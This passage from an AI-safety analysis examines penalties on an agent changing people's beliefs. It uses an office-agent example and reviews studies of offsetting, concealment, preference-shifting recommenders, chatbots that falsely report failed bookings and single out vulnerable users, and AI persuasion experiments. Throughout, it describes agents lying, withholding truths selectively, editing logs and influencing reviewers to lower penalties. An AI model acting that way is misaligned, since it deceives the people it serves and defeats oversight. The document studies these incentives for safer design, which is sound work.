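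The agent could judge accuracy against its own beliefs. In Klassen and colleagues' planner, another agent's belief counts as correct if it matches what the planning agent believes. Suppose the office agent still thinks finance rejected the expense claim, but Ana phones finance and learns that they approved it. The agent would judge that her belief had become less accurate, so it would have a reason to argue her out of a true belief.

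Such an agent could also gain by staying ignorant. The planner can class someone's belief as a misconception only if the planning agent has an opinion on the matter. If designers penalized misconceptions, the agent could avoid the penalty by never checking whether what it had told people was true.

Outside records are safer as long as the agent can't edit them. If it can alter the access log, it can move p* instead of p. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* anticipates AI agents working as archivists and influencing which information stays accessible. An archivist agent with an accuracy penalty would control the evidence used to calculate that penalty.

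Often the records don't settle a question. If they make a claim 70% likely, p* is 0.7, and the agent is penalized for leaving Ana either 99% or 10% confident in it. The designer has to decide which records count and how much weight each deserves. *Architecting Trust* calls for agents calibrated to "both individual and collective epistemic norms", but Ana's norms and her employer's may differ, and p* can then match only one set.

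The objection is somewhat weaker if the designer applies the penalty only to beliefs about the agent's own conduct. The agent has most reason to reverse these beliefs, and the designer can check many of them against a log that the agent can't write to. The log can show whether the agent opened a particular file, for example, but it usually can't show whether anyone was harmed as a result.

Even with a perfect source of truth, an agent could change the world to fit the belief, for example by getting finance to reject the claim after all.

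### Allowing some means and charging for the rest

A rule about means asks how the agent changed Ana's mind. The designer charges for the total movement of her belief, but exempts any change that the agent brings about by open and truthful statements:

Σ mₜ · |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

Here mₜ is 0 for an exempt change and 1 for any other change that the agent causes.

In case A, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.8 for the false statement and none for the correction. In case B, it incurs 0.8 when Ana sees the file and another 0.8 if it lies to her. In case C, the leak carries no penalty, because the invitation was true and the agent sent it openly, but lying to cover up the leak carries a penalty of 0.8. The agent never gains by restoring Ana's earlier belief.

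However, the agent also gains nothing by correcting itself in case A, and staying silent adds nothing to the sum because the false belief doesn't change. A designer could subtract the 0.8 from the sum when the agent restores a belief by permitted means. That would reward the correction, but it would also reward the agent for finding a permitted way to undo a true belief.

Selective truth is one such way. The agent that asked sixteen colleagues and passed on only the four denials said nothing false, and it could openly say it was reporting what colleagues had said. A test that checks each statement separately would exempt all four, and Ana's belief would be back at 10%. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true.

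Definitions based on false content don't cover this case. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion by how each affects a target's decisions, and defines deception as introducing false inputs into the facts that the target reasons from. The four denials are genuine, so they don't count as false inputs.

The designer can respond by testing the message as a whole against everything relevant that the agent knows. Seeing all sixteen answers would have made Ana more confident that the agent opened the file, but seeing only the four denials makes her doubt it, so the message fails the test. The agent also fails if it sends her to an access log that it knows was switched off.

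This test is less demanding than an accuracy penalty, because it compares Ana's belief with the agent's evidence, so an agent that is honestly mistaken can pass. But the designer still needs a model of what Ana would conclude from all of that evidence, because the agent can't show her everything. It may have read thousands of documents, including some she shouldn't see, like the personnel file.

Ana responds to the tone of a message as well as its facts. *Open Challenges and Opportunities* notes that agents can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy without having demonstrated any competence. Two messages with the same facts could therefore change her beliefs by different amounts.

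### Deciding what counts as open

A reviewer can check whether the agent's statements are truthful by comparing them with its records. Openness is harder to check because it depends on what Ana understands about the message. One possible test is to make the agent include its reason for writing, such as "my penalty goes down if you believe this". With that reason included, the approval from finance in case A would still convince her, but she would probably stop believing the story about the screen in case B. The lie in case C also fails this test, even though everyone involved might be happy with it.

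It isn't clear who should apply the test. The agent benefits from a lenient verdict, and Ana can't assess what it has kept from her. The designer could write a list of permitted messages in advance, such as corrections that link to the original document. A list is easy to enforce, but the agent would be penalized for any ordinary explanation the designer hadn't thought of. A separate reviewer who can see the agent's records could judge those explanations, but this gives the agent a reason to influence the reviewer, who becomes another observer.

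Exempting messages that the agent doesn't *intend* to be misleading would be harder still. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments that changed one factor at a time in a language model's situation. The model's preferences changed with what the recipient knew and with the persona and objectives in the prompt. But a profit-maximizing persona still increased concealment even when concealment worked against its stated objective, and the paper concludes that the experiments don't yet identify a deceptive objective belonging to the model. Designers who used intent as the test would therefore have trouble telling whose intent they were measuring.

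### The path through the belief

The third approach puts no restriction on what the agent says and changes which of its effects count towards its reward. It relies on causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use to work out what an agent has a reason to control. The diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some of its nodes are the agent's decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximize), and the rest are everything else that matters. The part that concerns Ana is

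message to Ana → Ana's belief → penalty

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if there is a decision d such that, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent knows when it decides. The right-hand side is the utility it expects from the optimal policy. On the left, X alone takes the value it would have had under d, while the agent otherwise does what the optimal policy recommends. Take the ordinary penalty on distance from Ana's earlier belief, just after she has seen the file. If lying costs no task reward, the optimal policy is to lie. Let X be her belief and d the decision to leave her alone. Swapping in the belief she would then have lowers the agent's utility by 12, so the agent has an incentive to control what she believes.

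Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive exists for some choice of probabilities and payoffs exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, or whether the agent would satisfy it with a lie or a correction, so cases A, B and C all have the same diagram.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a related result, that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a chain runs through that outcome. Without the chain, the office agent would have no reason to aim at Ana's belief. It could still change her belief as a side effect, which an instrumental control incentive doesn't cover.

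Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends posts. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so a system rewarded for clicks may benefit from changing those opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original opinions. The system still has to find posts that people would like, but it gains no reward by changing their opinions.

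### Cutting the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call part of the state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, and give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. The agent then chooses the action a that maximizes

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z is the delicate part of the state and Z_ā is the value it would have if the agent took some default action ā instead. All the other effects of a count as usual.

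In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person blocks the short way, and the agent could push them into the river. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the agent evaluates pushing them as though they would still be standing there afterwards. Pushing therefore gains it nothing, and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by themselves, the agent takes the short way.

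Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set Z_ā. The designer can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how the state normally changes, or freeze the state at its present value. In each case, the value must not depend on the action the agent is evaluating, or the incentive returns.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use path-specific objectives to prevent deception. In one of their games, a player who is either weak or strong chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. A weak player would rather retreat, but it can defend to appear strong. If its training leaves out its influence on the opponent, it retreats instead of deceiving. This training also removes every reason to persuade, teach or coordinate. In their second game, a player can gain only by influencing the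 other's decision, honestly or not, so leaving out this influence gives it nothing to learn from.

They prefer a second method, which checks whole policies for deception and rejects those that fail. By their definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the first agent doesn't share that belief. This check might miss the lie in case B. They count an outcome as intended if the agent would have been willing to choose another policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The office agent's penalty depends on what Ana believes, so it would lie to her even if all her decisions were fixed, which means it doesn't intend her decision. The check would catch the lie only if the penalty were based on beliefs inferred from her decisions.

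Path-specific objectives also rely on the delicate state being stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not if someone fumbles with it. Political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, but Ana's belief about her expense claim isn't, because one careless message in case A moved it from 10% to 90%.

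### The same path deters and rewards

Applied to the impact penalty, the method treats Ana's belief as the delicate state. When the agent considers opening the file in front of her, the default is to leave it shut, which keeps her belief at 10%. The penalty uses that figure whatever the agent does, so it doesn't discourage the agent from opening the file. When the agent later considers lying, the default is to say nothing, which keeps her belief at 90%. The penalty is then 0.8 per step whether the agent lies or not.

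A penalty term that the agent can't affect doesn't influence its behaviour. If the designer cuts the causal path completely, the agent will behave as it would if the penalty left out beliefs.

It is hard to see how a complete cut could do anything else. The impact penalty discourages the agent from opening the file because Ana will find out and her belief will raise the penalty. This is a chain from a decision through her belief to the agent's utility, and a lie works through the same final arrow. Farquhar and colleagues in fact distinguish their aim from that of the impact penalties: they want an agent that doesn't use the delicate state as a means, whether or not the state changes. (Some theory of side effects avoids the problem by assumption, as when Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, have a person reveal the agent's true objective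 at a time that doesn't depend on anything the agent has done.)

### Counting only the first act

The designer could try to keep the deterrent without the reward by counting the path from the act that first changes Ana's belief and cutting the path from every later act. When the agent considers opening the file, the designer forecasts what Ana would believe if the agent had no further influence on her, and applies a penalty of 0.8 for each of the 20 steps, for a total of 16. Nothing the agent tells her afterwards changes this penalty, so it gains nothing by lying.

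The forecast has to leave out the agent's later plans. Farquhar and colleagues evaluate each action by assuming that the agent will then follow the policy it currently expects to follow. If that policy includes lying to Ana, her forecast belief returns to 10% after five steps, and the penalty for opening the file falls from 16 to 4. To prevent this, the designer would have to assume that the agent says nothing to Ana after opening the file.

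"First" also leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent would benefit if Ana believed that finance had rejected her claim. It could begin with a hint that raises her belief from 10% to 12%, for a penalty of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The message that then raises it to 90% is a later act, so it isn't penalized. To prevent this, the designer has to penalize later acts that move her further from her old belief, without rewarding those that move her back. This is the penalty on movement away only, with forecasts added, so the agent again has no reason to correct its mistake in case A.

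The agent can also still avoid the whole penalty of 16 by opening the file when Ana isn't looking. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues explains this, since the designer kept the chain from the first act through her belief to the penalty as a deterrent.

The table shows what each rule adds to the agent's penalty for opening the file and what the agent then gains or loses by restoring Ana's earlier belief.

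| Rule | Opening the file in view | Opening it unseen | A: correcting the mistake | B: lying about the file | C: hiding the party again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth | 0 | 16 | Saves 12 | Costs 12 | Costs 0.8 per step until the party |
| Error the agent adds | 0 | 16 | Saves 12 | Costs 12 | No effect |
| Movement, with open and truthful statements exempt | 0.8 | 0 | No effect | Costs 0.8 | Costs 0.8 |
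| Path through belief cut | 0 | 0 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| First act's path only | 16 | 0 | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The rules that penalize opening the file in view impose no penalty if Ana doesn't see it, while the two accuracy rules penalize the agent only if she doesn't. A designer could instead base the penalty for opening the file on the access log, regardless of who knows about the entry. The penalty on beliefs would then only have to cover errors that the agent adds, and the agent would reduce its penalty by correcting itself in case A and increase it by lying in case B. Leaks would still need a separate list, and the agent must not be able to write to the log.

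## What artificial agents have done in simulations and in use

Researchers have built agents that do some of what the office agent has reason to do. One undid its own work to lower an impact penalty, another kept a person from learning something true, and others lied about failures that would have lost them approval. None of these agents had a penalty for changing an observer's beliefs, so each result supports only part of the argument. Most of the results come from toy environments built between 2018 and 2022.

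### The vase goes back on the belt

The oldest result is the vase experiment in a paper that Krakovna and colleagues first published in 2018. An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt and let it break.

The agent learned this behaviour through training. It began by acting at random, relied more and more on what it had learned over 9,000 episodes, and then acted on that alone for another 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 such runs. They scored each agent from 0 if it put the vase back to 1 if it left the vase safe, and never showed the agent this score. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98, meaning it almost always left the vase safe, so the penalty caused the breakage.

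Every version of the penalty kept the vase safe with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline, but most versions did not with the inaction baseline. The table shows how the versions with the inaction baseline did in this environment and two others. In one of those two, the quickest way to reach a goal is to push a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. In the other, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal.

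| Deviation measure | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Puts it back | Pushes it into the corner | Leaves it alone |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Leaves it safe | Pushes it into the corner | Leaves it alone |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Puts it back | Avoids the corner | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Leaves it safe | Avoids the corner | Disables it |
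| Relative reachability, discounted, losses and gains | Puts it back | Avoids the corner | Leaves it alone |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | Puts it back | Avoids the corner | Leaves it alone |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sometimes puts it back | Avoids the corner | Disables it |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses and gains | Puts it back | Avoids the corner | Leaves it alone |

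Every design in the table has a fault. Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses gives the agent no reason to put the vase back, which seems useful for beliefs, but the agent disables its off switch. If the designer also counts gains, the agent leaves the switch alone but puts the vase back.

The experiment shows that a simple learner can discover offsetting for itself. Persuading a person would be much harder, because a person, unlike a vase, can doubt what the agent says. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and no such model exists for predicting what Ana would believe in that case.

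### Putting things where the person expects them

Klassen and colleagues did experiment with beliefs, although they didn't penalize changes to them. In the simulated kitchen of Klassen and colleagues, a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to do a task of her own. The robot sees everything. The person can't see into closed cupboards, and she doesn't see what the robot did. When the robot finishes, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

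α · E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the state of the kitchen when the robot leaves, h is what the person has observed, and V is the total reward she can expect from then on. E averages over the things she might want, since the robot doesn't know which. Each action normally reduces the reward of whoever takes it, robot or person, by 1. The weight α was 4.01, so the robot would take four extra actions to save her one.

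Klassen and colleagues compared this robot with two others. One had only its ordinary reward. The other received a bonus for the person's prospects too, but worked them out as though she could see everything. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of what each robot had done. (The letters come from their paper and don't correspond to Ana's three cases.)

| What the robot's reward includes | A | B | C | D | E |
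|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's prospects, given what she can see | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own task | −7 | 0 | Unable to finish | −10 | −8 |
| The person's prospects, as if she saw everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

In A, B and C, the robot takes dishes from one cupboard and utensils from another. A robot with only its ordinary reward leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quicker. In A, the person wants the dishes, so she then looks in the wrong cupboard first and loses 7. In C, she gives up after one cupboard and can't finish. A robot that assumes she sees everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, where she could reach it in fewer steps if she knew it was there. She loses 1 as a result in B, where she wants the utensils. A robot with the full method puts everything back where she expects it and loses 4 of its own reward by doing so.

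In D, the floor is wet, and a robot taking the quickest route knocks over the warning sign. The person then slips and loses 10. The robot that assumes she sees everything also knocks the sign over because, as Klassen and colleagues explain in the workshop paper, a person who sees everything wouldn't need it. The robot with the full method walks around the sign and loses 2.

In A to C, the robot makes the world match the person's belief. She thinks the dishes are in the right-hand cupboard, so it makes sure they are. This is the honest way for an agent to keep someone's belief unchanged. It works completely here because she never saw the dishes move. It would not work completely with Ana, because she would still remember seeing the personnel file.

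Experiment E is closer to concealment. A cupboard contains expired food, and if the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food but not that it has expired. She loses 3 getting to it and another 5 when it makes her sick. The robot therefore closes the door, and she never learns about the food. She is better off not knowing, but the bonus depends only on how well she does, so the robot would have the same reason to hide any truth that made her do worse. Telling her that the food has expired would be better, but none of the actions Klassen and colleagues list would let the robot do this.

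The same bonus could reward the office agent for lying about the personnel file. Suppose the designer describes Ana's goal as approving expense claims, and looking into the file would take up her afternoon. She can then expect to do better at that goal if the agent talks her out of looking. The designer could add finding out about misuse to her goals, but would have to think of that beforehand.

Klassen and colleagues mention a version that caps the bonus at what the person could have expected at the start, so that the robot gains nothing by leaving her better off. The cap wouldn't stop the robot from closing the cupboard, because leaving the door open would make her worse off than before.

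In the experiments, the robot always finishes before the person arrives. It can keep her from forming a belief, but it never encounters her after she has learned something it didn't want her to know. The experiments therefore can't show whether it would try to change her mind.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues proposed a reward for keeping a person's beliefs stable, which bears more directly on that question. It was one of several they considered that depend on a robot's model of what a person believes. In experiment E, this reward would give the robot a reason to close the cupboard, because seeing the food would change the person's beliefs. In A, it might give the robot no reason to put the dishes back, since the person will still believe they are in the right-hand cupboard until she looks. If the designer stops counting the reward when the robot leaves, hiding a change earns as much as reversing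 it. If the designer keeps counting until she opens the cupboard, the robot has to put the dishes back or keep her from looking.

### Recommenders that changed their users

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalized a simulated recommender for changing its users' preferences. At each step, a simulated user picks an item from a list and forms an expectation of what the system will show her later. Her preferences then move towards what she expects to get, so the recommender can change them partly by changing her beliefs about what it will show her.

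Carroll and colleagues started all the users with similar tastes. They made users with certain other tastes more predictable and so easier to please, so a recommender that planned ahead would gain by changing users' tastes. The recommender they trained for long-term engagement did change them. They then trained another with two extra terms in its reward. The first measured how well the items a user picked would have suited her original tastes. The second measured how well they would have suited the tastes she would have developed if shown items at random, a stand-in for having no recommender. These are roughly the starting-state and inaction baselines, applied to a person.

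| How well the items suited | Without the extra terms | With the extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her tastes under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The extra terms kept users much closer to both baselines. Engagement fell by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight.

With the extra terms, the items suited users' original tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). The recommender seems to have kept serving users' old tastes after those tastes had changed. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that blindly optimized for original tastes would actively try to keep people's preferences static. They didn't separately test whether such a system would reverse a change. That test would have been closer to the office agent's situation, because Ana has already changed her mind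 when the agent decides what to tell her.

Nobody can directly observe a user's tastes outside a simulation, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to estimate them from past choices. The model correctly ranked the recommenders with the extra terms above those without them, but it scored those without them far too high. It estimated a total of 7.17 across the three measures for the worst of these, whose true total was 3.36. A penalty based on estimated beliefs could similarly be too low for the agents that manipulate people most.

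Farquhar and colleagues tried to remove the recommender's incentive to change preferences instead of penalizing the change. In their simulation, users become more interested in the topics they are shown, and those who click on an article visit more often. A population of recommenders learns side by side, and every ten steps copies of the best replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders that make users predictable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore selected recommenders by the clicks each would have received if it hadn't influenced anyone's preferences.

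Over 2,000 steps, the recommendations were about as accurate as before, and users' preferences drifted more slowly but didn't stop drifting. Accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly, which strengthens their interest in those topics even if the system gains nothing from it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random.

A smaller experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows what an agent without such an incentive does after an accident. A person blocked the short way to an ice cream, and the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by mistake. It then took the short way, since the path was clear. If an agent like this misled Ana by mistake about her expense claim, it would exploit her false belief whenever that helped with its task.

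### Chatbots trained on approval

A recommender can only choose what to show, but a chatbot can also say things that aren't true. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots starting from Llama 3 8B, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that these users rated especially high or low.

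In one of the four settings, users ask the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that they can't see. They tend to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentions the error. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In this setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. At other times it suggested that they might not want to go after all, or kept asking for details as though it hadn't yet tried to book.

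The chatbot's reward, like the office agent's, depends on what someone believes, and a false statement is an easy way to produce the rewarded belief. But the user never saw the error, so the chatbot only had to keep her from finding out. It also gained nothing from restoring an earlier belief as such, since a user who had expected the booking to fail would have been just as pleased to hear that it had worked.

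Williams and colleagues then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead it learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. A penalty on false statements could have a similar effect on the office agent. Without saying anything false, the agent might get Ana to drop the matter of the personnel file by asking whether she really has time for an investigation this week.

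In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, and only some of them would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users would do so, the chatbot learned to recognize them from information about their character. It encouraged the habit in those users and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for toxic language and for telling people what they want to hear showed no difference from the original model.

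An agent with a reachability penalty would also have a reason to treat trusting and sceptical observers differently. It can restore a trusting observer's old beliefs more easily, so it incurs a smaller penalty for what she sees. It might open personnel files in front of her but behave impeccably in front of her more sceptical colleagues. A tester who played a sceptical observer would therefore learn little about how the agent behaves in front of trusting ones.

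These results all come from simulated users, and outside the therapy setting Williams and colleagues assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. Llama 3 8B is also far weaker than current models, though larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. With conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbots didn't become noticeably more harmful.

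Williams and colleagues cite documented cases of companies collecting real users' conversations with a deployed chatbot, retraining the chatbot on them and deploying it again. The incentive in the booking experiment could therefore arise in ordinary products.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn to misreport what it has done when someone's false belief earns it a reward. It doesn't show that a penalty on belief changes would have the same effect. A deployed agent that hides a change it has made doesn't show this either, because it might have learned that people rate it higher when nothing seems to have gone wrong, be following an instruction, or be imitating the way people write about their own mistakes.

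### A direct test

To find out whether a belief penalty leads agents to deceive people, researchers would have to train agents that differ only in their penalty. They could use the office setting, with one language model processing expense claims and another playing Ana. Each episode would have a scripted opening. In half of them, the agent wrongly tells Ana that finance rejected her claim, and in the other half, she sees the agent open a personnel file. After that, the agent can keep working, tell her the truth or tell her something false, and every message reduces its task reward.

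After each message, the researchers ask Ana how likely she thinks it is that finance rejected her claim, or that the agent opened the file. They use her answer to calculate the penalty. The question itself could make a person suspicious, but if a model plays Ana, the researchers can ask a copy of the model and delete the copy afterwards.

Four groups of agents would be enough to begin with. One has no penalty on beliefs, and the table shows how the other three are expected to behave compared with that group.

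| Penalty | After the mistaken rejection | After the personnel file |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from her old belief, at every step | Corrects her more often | Lies more often |
| Total movement of her belief | Corrects her less often | Lies less often |
| Distance from the truth | Corrects her more often | Lies less often |

The last group matters because any penalty on beliefs might make agents talk to Ana more, which would give them more chances to say something false. An accuracy penalty also gives the agent a reason to talk to her, but no reason to lie. If only the agents in the first row lied more, the extra talking wouldn't explain the difference.

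The timing of the lies would be further evidence of whether the penalty causes them. Suppose a lie immediately returns Ana's belief from 90% to 10% but reduces the agent's task reward by 5. With β at 1, the lie reduces the penalty by 0.8 for every remaining step, so it is worthwhile only if at least seven steps remain. The minimum is 13 steps with β at 0.5 and four with β at 2. Agents that lie because of the penalty should roughly follow these minimums, whereas agents that lie out of habit would have no reason to. The match probably won't be exact, since training is noisy.

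The agents would have to learn from the penalty, because a model that was only told about it in a prompt might act as it thought the story required. The booking experiment suggests that a few rounds of training could be enough. The researchers might avoid the instability that Williams and colleagues found in longer conversations by adding up the penalty for all the remaining steps and applying it right after the agent's message.

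A variation could test for interference by using true news unrelated to the agent, such as the department's move to another building. Only agents with the starting-state baseline would gain by telling Ana that the move has been canceled. They would be interfering with her beliefs in the same way that the earlier agent interfered with the sushi by pushing it off the belt.

The researchers would need about 430 episodes per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of lying from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. That many episodes are easy to simulate. But the researchers would also have to repeat the training several times for each penalty, because all the episodes from one trained model reflect a single training run, which might have gone differently.

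An agent might learn to change Ana's answers to the question without changing what she would do, so the researchers should also record whether she then checks the access log. They couldn't rely on the agent's account of its reasons. When Williams and colleagues let their therapy chatbot reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

If the agents in the first row lied no more than those without a belief penalty, the reason would be unclear. Their earlier safety training might have kept them from lying despite the incentive, or they might never have tried a lie during training and so never learned that lying lowered the penalty. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by scripting lies into some of the early episodes. If agents still didn't lie after experiencing the lower penalty, the incentive would probably be too weak to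 matter for models like these, at least when Ana believes what she hears. With real people in her place, how much a lie lowered the penalty would also depend on how much of an earlier belief a message can restore.

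## How far people's beliefs can be returned in experiments

A penalty on belief changes gives an agent a reason to restore Ana's earlier belief only if the agent can change her belief back and can tell that it has. Researchers have tested both abilities on people, though never with an agent that had such a penalty. Most participants began with a doubtful or false belief, so they are more like Ana in case A, where the agent misinformed her about her expense claim, than in case B, where she saw the agent open a personnel file.

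### One conversation with a chatbot

Psychologists used to have little success in reducing belief in conspiracy theories. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a 2023 review, found mostly small effects from the most common approach, priming people, for example to think analytically. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tried argument instead in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, either arguing about the theory or discussing something unrelated.

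Arguing with the model lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversation in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound.

Those figures come from the original article, whose data had errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, from September 2026, has 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and its abstract still gives a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan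 Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. Boissin, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that the effect holds even when people think the AI is a human.

A reachability penalty depends less on the average change in belief than on how many people cross the designer's boundary between states. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the others. If a designer treated every rating below the midpoint as one state, "doesn't believe the theory", the model could move a believer into that state about a quarter of the time in a single conversation of about eight minutes.

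### There and back

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come closest to measuring whether a belief can be shifted and then returned to where it started. Their participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75. For about half of them, a model that was allowed to invent evidence argued that the theory was true. Afterwards, these participants read that the AI had probably told them falsehoods, and then a second model rebutted the false claims one by one.

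| Change in belief, in points | Study 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Study 2: standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the model argued for the theory | Up 13.6 | Up 11.9 |
| After the correction | Down 19.2 | Down 15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | 5.8 below | 3.2 below |

(The rows don't add up exactly, because the researchers adjusted the first for people's starting beliefs.)

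On average, people returned to within six points of their original belief. They ended slightly more sceptical than they began, which was usually more accurate, since a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Individuals could end up much further from where they started. One participant in the second study began 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour, rose to 99% and finished at 10%.

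If an agent were penalized for distance from the old belief, that correction would reduce its penalty only a little. This participant's old belief was 49%, and the correction moved him from 99% to 10%. With β at 1, the penalty would fall from 0.50 to 0.39 per step. The agent would get a smaller penalty by rebutting only some of the false claims and stopping when the participant was unsure again.

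The experiment also made correction easy. The second model had the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, so it could use that record to identify what to correct. Participants had also just agreed that they had probably heard false claims, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They gave their final rating straight after the correction, so it is not known whether their beliefs later changed again.

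### Lies and selected truths

In their third study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The model still raised belief in the conspiracy theories, but by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out context.

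This matters for a rule that exempts truthful statements from the penalty, because if the same proportion applied to the office agent, the rule would leave it with more than half of its power to mislead. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives the selective use of facts as a case where the line between rational persuasion and manipulation may be unclear.

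In the fourth study, newer models were allowed to invent evidence but kept their ordinary safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Whether an agent acts on an incentive to deceive may therefore depend on training unrelated to its impact penalty, although these models were following a prompt rather than pursuing a reward.

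These averages are all far below the 80 points between Ana's 90% and her old 10%. In the first study, only 7% of the people the model misled moved 40 points or more. Successful lies might still make later ones easier. The people misled in the first study came to trust AI more, and across all four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction.

### Better than experts, but not for long

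*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The models moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

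The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

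An agent that is better at persuasion counts as closer to the baseline, so it would help if the designer limited the length and speed of the agent's messages. The agent would then need more steps to persuade Ana, which makes the lie harder. With a discount, it would also incur a larger penalty for changing her mind in the first place.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies, a median of ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

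The effect of the conspiracy dialogues, by contrast, hadn't faded after two months. The two results need not conflict, because the delay was longer in the policy study and people may hear more about policies afterwards than about old conspiracy theories. But if a lie took Ana from 90% to 10% and its effect faded like that of the policy arguments, she would be back at about 79% ten months later. The agent would have to repeat the lie, and each repetition would give her another chance to notice.

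### What a retraction leaves behind

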